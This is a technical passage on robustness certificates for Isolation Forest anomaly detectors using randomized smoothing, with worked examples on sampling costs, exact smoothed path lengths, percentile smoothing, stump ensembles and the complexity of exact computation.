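A noisy copy passes through at most 8 splits in each of the 100 trees, so one vote takes at most 800 comparisons. Other steps, such as drawing the noise and adding up the path lengths, involve similar work. The table is based on an illustrative processor speed of 100 million comparisons a second, not a measured one.

| Noisy copies per record | Comparisons | Time per record | Time for a million records |
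|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80,000 | 0.0008 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | 8 million | 0.08 seconds | 22 hours |
| 100,000 | 80 million | 0.8 seconds | 9 days |

By comparison, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. Sampling is therefore much less of an obstacle for a forest than for a large neural network. An operator could run PREDICT with a few hundred copies on every event and run CERTIFY only on the most important events.

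The forest can also stop early on each copy without changing any label. In the example forest, the label must be "normal" once the running total of path lengths passes 755, which takes about 76 trees if the average path length is 10.

### Errors over a million events

The error rate α applies to each event separately. With α = 0.001, up to 1,000 certificates in a million may have too large a radius. Most of these errors would be small, since a large overestimate requires a much less likely set of votes.

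An operator who wants all million certificates to be valid at once, with probability 99.9%, can divide α by a million. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it holds even if the events are related. The stricter α of 10⁻⁹ reduces the radius only slightly. For the example point with 9,929 of 10,000 votes, the radius falls from 2.32σ to about 2.21σ. The limit for 10,000 unanimous votes falls from 3.20σ to 2.87σ, and restoring it to 3.20σ takes three times as many copies.

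The stricter setting makes sense when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose they find a record whose a(x) is barely above one half, so that g labels it an anomaly. With α = 0.001, PREDICT has up to a 0.05% chance of returning "normal" each time they submit it, because the two-sided test divides α between the two labels. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is up to 39%. With α = 10⁻⁹, it is less than one in a million.

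These calculations assume fresh noise for every query. If an attacker can predict the noise, they can search in advance for a record on which those draws give the wrong majority.

### Forcing an abstention

An attacker may also try to stop the detector from giving an answer. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The label of g stays the same, but PREDICT abstains because the vote is too close to identify the leading label from its samples.

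A change of length 2σ to the example point could lower the probability of "normal" from 0.993 to 0.674. PREDICT with 100 copies needs 67 matching votes to return a class, so it would abstain about 42% of the time, even though the change is within the radius of 2.45σ.

To keep abstentions rare, we can require the top class to have a clear majority throughout the region. With 100 copies, a top-class probability of 0.80 keeps the abstention rate below 0.1%. The guarantee from the previous section keeps this probability above 0.80 for input changes up to (2.45 − Φ⁻¹(0.80))σ ≈ 1.61σ. With 10,000 copies, a probability of 0.533 is enough, and the allowed change rises to 2.37σ. Using more copies therefore protects against forced abstentions as well as increasing the certified radius.

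The operator still has to decide how the system handles abstentions. If it lets the affected events through, an attacker gains as much by forcing an abstention as by evading detection. If it treats them as alarms, evasion becomes harder, but an attacker can create false alarms by altering normal records. A second round with more copies resolves most abstentions, provided the two rounds share the error allowance α.

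### Drawing fewer samples

Some records need far fewer copies than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number separately for each input. They set a maximum, such as 100,000, and a limit on how much radius they will lose compared with using that maximum. They use a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum to get a rough interval for p_A, then use a precomputed table to find the smallest sample that keeps the loss within the limit.

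On 500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 1.0, this method cut the total time from 962 to 250 minutes, with a maximum loss of 0.05. It averaged about 26,000 copies per image. Giving every image that many took the same time but led to losses of up to 0.35. The method uses most of its samples on inputs with p_A near 1, where the radius depends most strongly on n. It would therefore save less time on a stream of mostly clear-cut normal records than on a stream of borderline ones.

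Chen and colleagues, however, include the pilot votes in the final count, although those votes have already influenced the label and the sample size. The standard Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not cover this reuse. Discarding the pilot votes before calculating the bound would fix the problem but require 1,000 extra copies.

Often an operator only needs to know whether the radius reaches a fixed value r. Horváth and colleagues test this in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. After each stage, CERTIFY stops if the lower bound is high enough to certify radius r, or if an upper bound suggests that r cannot be certified. Each of the four stages uses an error rate of α/4, so the total error rate is at most α.

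With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of the test images for one image classifier, and only 3% reached the last stage. The method needed about 20 times fewer copies than a fixed sample of 100,000. At r = 0.75, it needed only about 6 times fewer. That radius is 3σ, and 100 unanimous votes at the stricter error rate can certify a radius of only 1.41σ, so the first stage could reject images but not certify them.

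Voráček replaces the fixed stages with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all the intervals contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the result as often as they like and stop at any time.

One construction checks the votes whenever the total reaches a power of two. The check at 2^k votes uses an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)), and these rates add up to α. Proving a radius of 1σ at the example point requires a lower bound of at least 0.841 on the top class's probability. At 64 votes the error rate is 0.001/42, and 64 unanimous votes give a bound of 0.847, which is enough. The first 64 votes are unanimous in about 63% of runs. Nearly all the other runs succeed at the next check, at 128 votes, because it allows for a few dissenting votes.

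The second construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of p, a gambler bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if p were correct. If p is correct, the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 1/α is at most α. Once the money has grown that much, we can rule out p.

Voráček compared these methods with the staged procedure on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, measuring the average number of copies each needed to decide whether an image had a given certified radius.

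| Radius | Staged procedure | Checks at powers of two | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The guarantee is the same for a forest, but the savings depend on its records. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses similar sequences for models that return numerical scores.

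### Proxy certificates

Two methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling with a prediction of its result. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict the label probabilities under noise from the original input. It then compares the model's predictions with sampled lower bounds for a separate set of inputs, and lowers the predictions by a margin large enough to cover most of the overestimates.

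On four image datasets, the share of images certified correctly was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained by sampling 10,000 copies. The second model needed one evaluation per image, and the computation this saved made up for the computation used in training after 50,000 to 100,000 images. However, the main comparison allowed both methods an error rate of 25%. For the second model, this rate is an average over inputs, so the errors could be concentrated on particular kinds of input.

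Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace only the certification step, using a proxy that adds noise to the input once and approves the label if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full sampling certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs and check how often the proxy approves inputs that the full certificate rejects. The guarantee limits how often, on average over future inputs, an attack changes the label and the proxy still approves it.

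The experiment used 2,048 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and an allowed error rate of 5%. The full method used 50 noisy copies to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy needed one model call for certification, but choosing the label still took 50. The fallback version ran the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an image.

| Method | Model calls per image | Images certified | Certified and correctly labelled |
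|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 2,000 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| Proxy with fallback | 829 | 72.4% | not given |

The proxy's measured error rate was 2.29%. The fallback version certified slightly more images than full sampling because it also accepted some that the full method could not certify.

The proxy becomes much weaker at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for full sampling, and at 0.75 it certified none. This is because the calibration rule is stricter at larger radii. To allow for an attack of length r, the error rate on unaltered inputs must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at r = 0.14 but only 0.08% at r = 0.75. The rule also adds one assumed error to the count, so the estimate from 500 inputs can't be lower than 1/501, or 0.2%. Reaching 0.08% would take about 1,200 inputs with no errors.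 A version that samples heavily during calibration avoids this limit and certifies some images at 0.75.

An average guarantee is a poor fit for anomaly detection. If 1% of events are anomalies, a detector could wrongly approve an altered label for each one and still meet an overall error limit of 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit for rare classes. They also assume that the unaltered inputs resemble the calibration data, whereas an attacker may produce a new kind of anomaly. The proxy needs a confidence value to compare with a threshold, which a forest that returns only hard labels does not provide. A forest's votes take little computation, so sequential sampling is the better choice here. It reduces the number of copies and keeps the guarantee for each event.

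## Smoothing the path length and computing it exactly

A vote records which side of the threshold each noisy copy's mean path length falls on, but not how far from the threshold it is. An operator can instead average the mean path length over the noise and compare that average with the threshold. For a neural network, such an average usually has to be estimated by sampling because, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes, a closed formula is often infeasible. For a forest, the average has an exact formula because the leaves are boxes and the Gaussian probability of a box is easy to calculate.

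### The probability of reaching a leaf

Suppose a leaf box extends from lᵢ to uᵢ in feature i. A noisy copy of x lands in the box if every feature lands between its two limits. The noise is independent across features, so the probabilities multiply:

P(leaf) = ∏ᵢ [ Φ((uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ) − Φ((lᵢ − xᵢ)/σ) ].

A feature that no split on the path uses has limits of −∞ and ∞, so its factor is 1. A leaf at depth 8 therefore has at most eight factors other than 1, however many features the data has.

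Horváth and colleagues give this formula for a single tree in an appendix to their paper on decision stumps. The Φ⁻¹ in their Gaussian version is a misprint for Φ, since their general version defines each factor as the difference between two cumulative probabilities.

For example, a tree grown on four training points with a depth limit of 2 might split feature 1 at 0.5 at the root, then split feature 2 at 1.0 in the left branch. One leaf still holds two training points, so its path length is 2 + c(2) = 3. For the point x = (0, 0) and σ = 0.5, the splits lie one and two standard deviations away, so the formula needs only Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

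| Leaf box | Path length | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| feature 1 below 0.5, feature 2 below 1.0 | 3 | 0.841 × 0.977 = 0.822 |
| feature 1 below 0.5, feature 2 at least 1.0 | 2 | 0.841 × 0.023 = 0.019 |
| feature 1 at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.159 |

The expected path length is 3 × 0.822 + 2 × 0.019 + 1 × 0.159 ≈ 2.66. Without noise, the point's path length is 3.

### Adding up the forest

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the same calculation works for a forest of T trees:

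m(x) = (1/T) × Σ over trees Σ over leaves (path length × P(leaf)).

We call m(x) the smoothed path length. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for an Isolation Forest. The forest formula, its use in the certificates below, and all the numbers for the example forest are our own.

The formula holds even when trees share features, as those in an Isolation Forest almost always do. If a second tree is an exact copy of the one above, the expected mean path length of the pair is still 2.66. It would also be 2.66 if the second tree used two other features but had the same three probabilities.

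The probability of a particular mean path length depends on whether the trees share features. Both trees give a path length of 1 with probability 0.159 if they are copies, but with probability 0.159² ≈ 0.025 if they use different features. Horváth and colleagues need the full distribution of the ensemble's output, so they extend their method only to trees that share no features. Computing the smoothed path length requires only the expected value, so this restriction doesn't apply.

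The calculation is also fast. A program can walk through each tree, computing one value of Φ and updating one factor at each split. The example forest has at most 25,500 splits, so this takes at most about as many steps as running 32 noisy copies of the input through the forest, although computing Φ takes longer than comparing two numbers. The calculation uses no random draws, so there is no error rate α and no abstention. An attacker also gains nothing by repeating a query.

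In *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024) use the same leaf probabilities to measure how important a group of features is. They add noise to those features and calculate the average squared change in the ensemble's output. This requires the probability that a noisy copy lands in two given leaves of different trees at once. The overlap of the two leaf boxes is also a box, so the product formula still applies, even when the trees share features.

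Their method also gives the variance of the mean path length under noise, which is the average squared change minus the square of the average change. For the three-leaf tree, that is 0.654 − 0.113 ≈ 0.54. However, the running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. The example forest can have 51,100 nodes, or about 2.6 billion pairs. At the illustrative speed of 100 million steps a second, the exact calculation for one record would take 26 seconds, while scoring 100,000 noisy copies of it would take 0.8 seconds.

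### A certificate for the smoothed path length

An average can support a certificate if it can't change too quickly as the input moves. The anomaly probability a(x) is the average of a function that is always 0 or 1, and Φ⁻¹(a(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. Salman and colleagues prove the same limit for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1.

As in the proof of the smoothing theorem, the worst case is a half-space, where the function is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Among functions with the same average at a given input, its average changes fastest as the input moves. When the input moves straight towards the boundary, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance.

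In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) use a related result for saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a network's decision. They compare the smoothed scores of two pixels, and their bound contains 2‖δ‖/σ because an attack can lower one score while raising the other. With a forest, only the smoothed path length changes and the threshold is fixed, so its bound needs only ‖δ‖/σ.

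To apply the result, we rescale path lengths to lie between 0 and 1. Let h_min be the shortest path length in each tree, averaged over the trees, and let h_max be the longest, averaged in the same way. The forest's mean path length always lies between these limits. With a threshold of t, the new detector returns "anomaly" when m(x) ≤ t, and its certified radius is

R = σ |Φ⁻¹((m(x) − h_min)/(h_max − h_min)) − Φ⁻¹((t − h_min)/(h_max − h_min))|.

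Suppose the example forest has h_min = 2 and h_max = 14, which is about the path length of a leaf at depth 8 with 30 training points. The example point has a smoothed path length of 10, which rescales to 0.667, and the threshold of 7.55 rescales to 0.4625. The radius is (0.431 + 0.094)σ ≈ 0.52σ, compared with 2.45σ for the vote.

### Why the radius is so much smaller

The bound uses only the average and the two limits, so it must hold for the worst forest that fits them. In that forest, noisy copies have a path length of 14 on one side of a flat boundary and 2 on the other. Two thirds of the copies fall on the side with 14, so the average is 10. Moving the input by 0.52σ towards the boundary lowers the average to 7.55.

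The real example point's path lengths have a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 5.7 in the worst case. An average over 100 trees will usually vary much less than its limits allow, so the bound will often be loose for forests.

The certified radius can be nearly exact for a single tree. The three-leaf tree above almost always returns a path length of 1 or 3, the two ends of its range. With a threshold of 2, the smoothed path length has a certified radius of 0.96σ, or 0.48, and the true distance to the nearest input with a different label is about 0.49. The vote's certified radius is slightly smaller, at 0.92σ.

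The radius also depends on the limits on path length. If the example forest's path lengths could range from 1 to 18 instead of 2 to 14, the radius would fall from 0.52σ to 0.37σ. Chiang and colleagues point out that the bound is loosest for averages near the middle of the range and tightest near the ends. With limits of 2 and 14, a gap of 2.45 between the average and the threshold gives a radius of 0.52σ for the example point, but the same gap would give 0.82σ if the average were 5.45 and the threshold were 3.

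Levine and colleagues also found that their bound was too loose to be useful for plain averages of saliency maps on ImageNet photographs. They obtained much larger certificates by setting the highest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, which is close to voting on hard labels. A softer version that set the lowest scores to 0 and capped the top 1%, but let the scores in between vary, worked almost as well.

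A forest's operator could also cap the path lengths of the deepest leaves. This only changes the numbers stored in the leaves, so the calculation stays exact, but it creates a different base detector, which would need its own threshold.

### Using more than the average

Information about the spread of path lengths gives a larger radius without changing the detector. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a certificate from the variance C of the output under noise. If the average can move by ε before the label changes, the certified radius is

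R = σ √(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

One way to derive this formula uses the ratio of the noise density centred on x + δ to the density centred on x. The change in the average path length equals the covariance, under the noise at x, between the path length and this ratio. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the ratio's standard deviation is √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1), so the average can change by at most √C times that amount. Setting this limit equal to ε and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

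For the example point, ε = 10 − 7.55 = 2.45 and C = 1, so the radius is σ√(ln 7.0) ≈ 1.40σ. This is more than twice the radius from the range, and it needs no limits on the path length.

Zhang and Frank also use the gradient of the smoothed output. For a forest, differentiating the leaf probabilities gives this gradient exactly. Its length can't exceed √C/σ, which is 1/σ for the example point. The radius is 1.49σ when the gradient is zero and 1.50σ when its length is 0.9/σ. It reaches 2.45σ only at the maximum length of 1/σ, because all the variation then comes from a straight-line trend. In their experiment on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, adding the gradient gave significantly larger radii than earlier methods. A forest made of many small steps may benefit less.

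The full distribution of path lengths is even more informative. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the distribution of a neural network's confidence scores to bound their average, and reports better guarantees on two image datasets than those from a bound that ignores the distribution.

For a forest, we can apply the half-space bound to the probability that the path length exceeds s, for every value of s, and add up the results to bound the average path length. The example point's path lengths follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Moving the point a distance r lowers each probability by at most as much as shifting this distribution down by r/σ would. The average therefore stays above 7.55 for every move shorter than 2.45σ.

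| What the certificate uses | Radius at the example point |
|---|---|
| average and range | 0.52σ |
| average and variance | 1.40σ |
| average, variance and gradient | 1.40σ to 2.45σ |
| full distribution | 2.45σ |

The last radius equals the vote's radius, so most of the original gap came from discarding information rather than from averaging. However, only the average is quick to compute exactly. The variance is slow, and the full distribution requires either sampling or a more complicated calculation.

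### Why not smooth the anomaly score

A path-length threshold of 7.55 and a score threshold of 0.6 give the same labels without noise, but averaging the score has two disadvantages once noise is added.

The exact calculation no longer works because the exponential in the score turns the sum over trees into a product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated, and trees that share features receive the same noise, so their factors are generally correlated.

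The other is that the exponential gives extra weight to short paths. Suppose a point's noisy copies have path lengths that follow a normal distribution with mean 7.60 and standard deviation 2. The smoothed path length is above 7.55, so the label is "normal". The average score is about 0.603, which is above 0.6, so averaging scores would give the label "anomaly". An operator who averages scores would have to choose a new threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

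### Averaging and voting give different detectors

The smoothed path length can also give a different label from the vote, as the mean score did in the earlier example with scores of 0.61 and 0.40. A certificate for one detector therefore does not apply to the other.

Averaging has the advantage of producing a score as well as a label. For changes of up to 0.25σ, the bound from the range keeps the example point's smoothed path length between 8.86 and 11.02. This interval does not depend on the threshold, so it remains valid if the operator changes the threshold or sorts alerts by score.

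The vote's radius is valid for only one threshold and depends heavily on which threshold is chosen. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* therefore also reports a certified AUC, which summarises robust performance over many thresholds.

### Percentile smoothing

Chiang and colleagues' percentile smoothing combines a numerical score with the vote's stronger guarantee. For a forest, let h_p(x) be the path length that a share p of the noisy copies do not exceed, so that h₀.₅ is the median. If the input changes by δ, the new percentile satisfies

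h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ).

The proof treats whether the path length is at most y as a binary label and applies the half-space bound to the probability that it is. The bound does not depend on the range of possible path lengths, so it would hold even if that range were infinite.

The example point has a median of 10. After a change of length σ, the new median lies between the original 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which are 9 and 11. The lower limit reaches the threshold of 7.55 at a change of length 2.45σ. This is exactly the majority vote's radius, because applying the threshold to the median gives the same label as the vote, except in ties.

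A percentile is also always a path length the forest can return, while an average might not be. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) also uses the median to smooth models with numerical outputs.

An operator can estimate the percentiles by sorting the path lengths of the noisy copies, then using a slightly more cautious position in the list to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 copies and a change of length σ, the 15.9th percentile is near position 1,587, but using position 1,474 gives a lower limit that holds with about 99.9% confidence. For the example point, this lowers the limit from 9.00 to about 8.95.

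Chiang and colleagues tested the method on software that locates objects in photographs, using 2,000 noisy copies per image. Average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, was 48.7% for the original system, 32.0% after smoothing and at least 4.2% under any attack within the certified distance. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so they concluded that the guarantee was probably quite loose. Part of the loss comes from matching lists of objects across noisy images, which a forest doesn't need to do because it returns a single number.

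### Extended Isolation Forest

The exact formula depends on each split using a single feature. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) introduces a variant that splits the data with randomly oriented hyperplanes, which in two dimensions are slanted lines. Each split compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff, and both the weights and the cutoff are random.

For a single slanted split, Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so a noisy copy of x stays on the same side of the hyperplane with probability Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from x to the hyperplane. When a path contains several slanted splits, these probabilities can't usually be multiplied, because the noise along two slanted directions is usually correlated. For example, if x lies on two hyperplanes whose normals are 60° apart, a noisy copy lands on the positive side of both with probability 1/3,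 but multiplying the separate probabilities would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The product is correct only when the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, a leaf at depth 8 can require an eight-dimensional Gaussian integral, which has no simple general formula. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) favours cuts more closely aligned with chosen features, but cuts only roughly aligned with them still have correlated noise.

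*Isolation forests* (2021) faces a related obstacle when calculating how densely training points fill each leaf box. It suggests treating each weighted sum as a new feature, which would turn the leaves back into boxes. The smoothing formula still would not apply, because the noise in the new features would be correlated. An operator can still use voting or percentile smoothing with an Extended Isolation Forest, but has to estimate the probabilities by sampling.

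## Computing the top-class probability exactly for hard labels

The exact formula for the smoothed path length does not give the top-class probability p_A. This is the probability that the sum of the path lengths falls on one side of the threshold, so it depends on how the trees' path lengths vary together as well as on their averages.

The three-leaf tree from the previous section gives path lengths of 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities 0.822, 0.019 and 0.159. A forest of two such trees returns "anomaly" when the mean path length is at most 2. If the second tree is a copy of the first, the label is "normal" with probability 0.822 and the certified radius is 0.92σ. If the second tree uses two other features, the path lengths are independent, the probability of "normal" is 0.707 and the radius is 0.55σ.

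Wrongly assuming independence can also produce false certificates. The example point has an average path length of 10 and a threshold of 7.55. Its mean path length has a standard deviation of 1 under the noise, because all the trees receive the same noisy record, so its true certified radius is 2.45σ. Suppose each tree's path length has a standard deviation of 2. Treating 100 such trees as independent would reduce the standard deviation of their mean to 0.2 and give a false certified radius of about 12σ.

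In principle, one way to compute the top-class probability exactly for any forest is to overlay the splits of all the trees and add up the Gaussian probabilities of the resulting boxes that have the top label. If the example forest had only one feature, its 25,500 splits would create at most 25,501 intervals, which are easy to sum over. Spread evenly over two features, the splits would create about 163 million rectangles, and over ten features about 10³⁴ boxes.

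### Forests of decision stumps

Horváth and colleagues (2022) avoid this growth for ensembles of decision stumps. They group the stumps by the feature each one splits on. A group's total output depends on one feature and is constant between neighbouring split values, so a group of k stumps has at most k + 1 possible outputs. The probability of each is the Gaussian probability of an interval. The noise is independent across features, so the outputs of different groups are also independent.

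The distribution of the sum can then grow one group at a time. Let Pᵢ(t) be the probability that the first i groups add up to t. Let vᵢⱼ be the output of group i on its interval j, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability of that interval. The calculation starts with P₀(0) = 1 and applies

Pᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Pᵢ₋₁(t − vᵢⱼ) × pᵢⱼ.

This is dynamic programming, a technique that stores the results of small problems and reuses them in larger ones. The number of different sums can still multiply with every feature, so Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid, usually of 100 steps, which makes many combinations share the same sum.

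An isolation tree becomes a stump if the operator sets its depth limit to 1. With a subsample of eight points, a split that isolates one point gives path lengths of 1 and 1 + c(7) ≈ 4.19. A split that separates two points from the other six gives 1 + c(2) = 2 and 1 + c(6) ≈ 3.90. Here is a small forest of our own, with path lengths rounded to whole numbers:

| Stump | Split | Path length below | Path length at or above |
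|---|---|---|---|
| A | feature 1 at 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | feature 1 at 1.0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | feature 2 at 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

For the point (0, 0) and σ = 0.5, stumps A and B form one group. Together they give 8 with probability 0.841, 5 with probability 0.136 and 3 with probability 0.023. Stump C adds 4 with probability 0.841 or 1 with probability 0.159.

| Sum of path lengths | How it arises | Probability |
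|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 + 4 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 5 + 4 or 8 + 1 | 0.248 |
| 7 | 3 + 4 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 5 + 1 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 3 + 1 | 0.004 |

If the detector returns "anomaly" when the sum is at most 8, the label "normal" has probability 0.956 and a certified radius of 1.70σ, or 0.85.

Rounding path lengths can change the detector's labels. The two combinations that give 9 in the table give 9.09 without rounding. With a threshold of 9, the original forest labels them normal and has a radius of 1.70σ, but the rounded forest labels them anomalies and has a radius of 0.55σ. An operator can deploy the rounded forest, so that the certificate describes the detector in use. Alternatively, they can get a valid lower bound on p_A for the original forest by rounding every path length down when certifying "normal" and up when certifying "anomaly".

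This problem is minor when the grid is fine. In an experiment on images of handwritten 1s and 5s, the average certified radius was 2.110 with 50 steps, 2.120 with 100, and 2.126 with 1,000 or 10,000. But with two, three or five steps, the ensemble gave every image the same label.

For 100 isolation stumps with ψ = 256, path lengths run from 1 to about 11.2. With ten features and a grid spacing of 0.1, the exact calculation takes at most about 1.1 million steps, roughly the same computation as passing 11,000 noisy copies through the same stumps.

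### What exact calculation adds

Horváth and colleagues compared their smoothed stumps with a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a detector labels correctly and certifies at the given ℓ2 radius.

| Task | Radius | Earlier method | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% |
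| images of shoes | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% |
| breast cancer records | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% |

Boosting, which trains stumps in sequence to correct earlier errors, raised the last three figures to 96.3%, 84.5% and 82.5%. The gains over the earlier method do not come from exact calculation alone. The earlier method certifies an ensemble without added noise and uses a conservative approximation, while Horváth and colleagues also trained their stumps to handle noise. Their ensemble for 2s and 6s was more accurate even on unaltered images, at 96.3% against 86.3%.

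Another experiment isolates the effect by certifying the same stumps both ways. It used the 1s and 5s with σ = 0.5.

| Method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 noisy copies | 0.680 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 copies | 1.102 | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 copies | 1.403 | 86.9% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 copies | 1.627 | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
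| exact | 2.161 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 40.5% |

The exact method's average radius is about 33% larger than the average from 100,000 copies. Almost all the gain comes from images with p_A very close to 1, because 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ (1.90 here), even when their votes are unanimous. Below that limit, the two methods give nearly the same radius. A forest would therefore gain most on clear normal records and very little on borderline anomalies.

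The gain also depends on the noise distribution. With uniform noise, which gives ℓ1 certificates, the average radius rose only from 3.456 to 3.467. The ℓ1 radius is proportional to p_A − 0.5, so a small error in p_A changes it little, whereas the Φ⁻¹ in the Gaussian radius magnifies small errors when p_A is near 1.

The exact calculation took about 0.00065 seconds per image, which would be 11 minutes for a million records.

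Floating-point precision still limits exact calculation. With σ = 0.25, the method certified 82.8% of the 1s and 5s at radius 1.5 but none at 2.0, which is 8σ. Certifying 8σ requires the less frequent label to have a probability below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Rounding therefore probably caused the sudden drop. A program can largely avoid this problem by summing the less frequent label's probability directly instead of subtracting p_A from 1.

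### What stumps miss

The main drawback of stumps for anomaly detection is that they cannot represent combinations of features, because the total path length in a stump forest is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature.

Suppose records with two low values or two high values are common, but records with one low and one high value are anomalies. The two mixed records use the same four contributions as the two common ones, so their path lengths have the same combined total. If both common records have path lengths above the threshold, at least one mixed record must too, and the forest will label it normal whatever the split values. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse an Isolation Forest detects anomalies when its trees have only one split.

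Deeper trees can represent combinations of features, but Horváth and colleagues extend their method only to trees that share no features, so that each tree can replace a feature group. An ordinary Isolation Forest does not meet this condition because every tree can use every feature. With ten features, a forest that met the condition could have at most ten trees with any splits.

Horváth and colleagues think this limit matters little in practice, because earlier research found deeper tree ensembles much more sensitive to small changes than stumps. That view is reasonable for the classification tasks they tested, where stumps were accurate, but less convincing for a detector that has to find unusual combinations.

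Later work does not seem to have removed the limit. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) also averages tree outputs over a smoothing distribution, but does so to improve accuracy rather than to certify predictions. Like the smoothed path length, this average can be calculated one tree at a time, so it doesn't matter that trees share features.

### Why a fast exact method for every forest is unlikely

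Computing p_A exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". For example, "(A and B) or (B and C)" has three solutions among the eight ways to set A, B and C to true or false.

Counting such solutions is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions exist. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) gives counting the solutions of a logical formula as a standard example. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve these problems in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Counting the solutions of a DNF formula remains #P-complete even if every term has only two conditions.

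Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, turn a DNF formula with n terms into a random forest. They build one tree per term, which votes 1 when its term is true, and add n − 1 trees that always vote 1. A single true term is then enough for a majority. We can adapt their construction to path lengths and Gaussian noise, using terms with two conditions each:

1. Use one feature for each variable, and call the variable true when the noisy feature is at least 0. Place x at 0 in every feature. Each variable is then true with probability one half, so all the ways to set the variables are equally likely.
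2. For each term, build a tree that checks one condition at the root and the other in the branch where the first holds. Give the leaf where both conditions hold a path length of 3, and give the other two leaves a path length of 2.
3. Label a noisy copy "normal" when the mean path length over the n trees exceeds 2.

The forest returns "normal" exactly when at least one term is true, so with d variables, the number of solutions is 2^d times the probability of "normal". Any fast method for computing that probability exactly would also count solutions quickly. For the example formula, the probability is 3/8. Its two trees are not independent because both use B, and treating them as independent would incorrectly give 7/16.

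An isolation tree can have these path lengths. A leaf at depth 1 with two identical training points has a path length of 1 + c(2) = 2, a leaf at depth 2 with one point also has 2, and a leaf at depth 2 with two identical points has 3. But random fitting would almost never place all the splits on a feature at the same value, so the argument applies to the worst case, not a typical forest.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study the closely related problem of finding what share of inputs keep a given prediction. They prove that this takes polynomial time for one decision tree but is #P-complete for an ensemble, even when every tree has a small fixed size. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) proves that counting the inputs on which a forest's vote is tied is also #P-complete.

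The problem is hard because the label depends on whether the sum crosses a threshold. The average and variance of the path length take only polynomial time to compute for the same trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) similarly proves that computing one version of Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, is NP-hard for trees that vote by majority.

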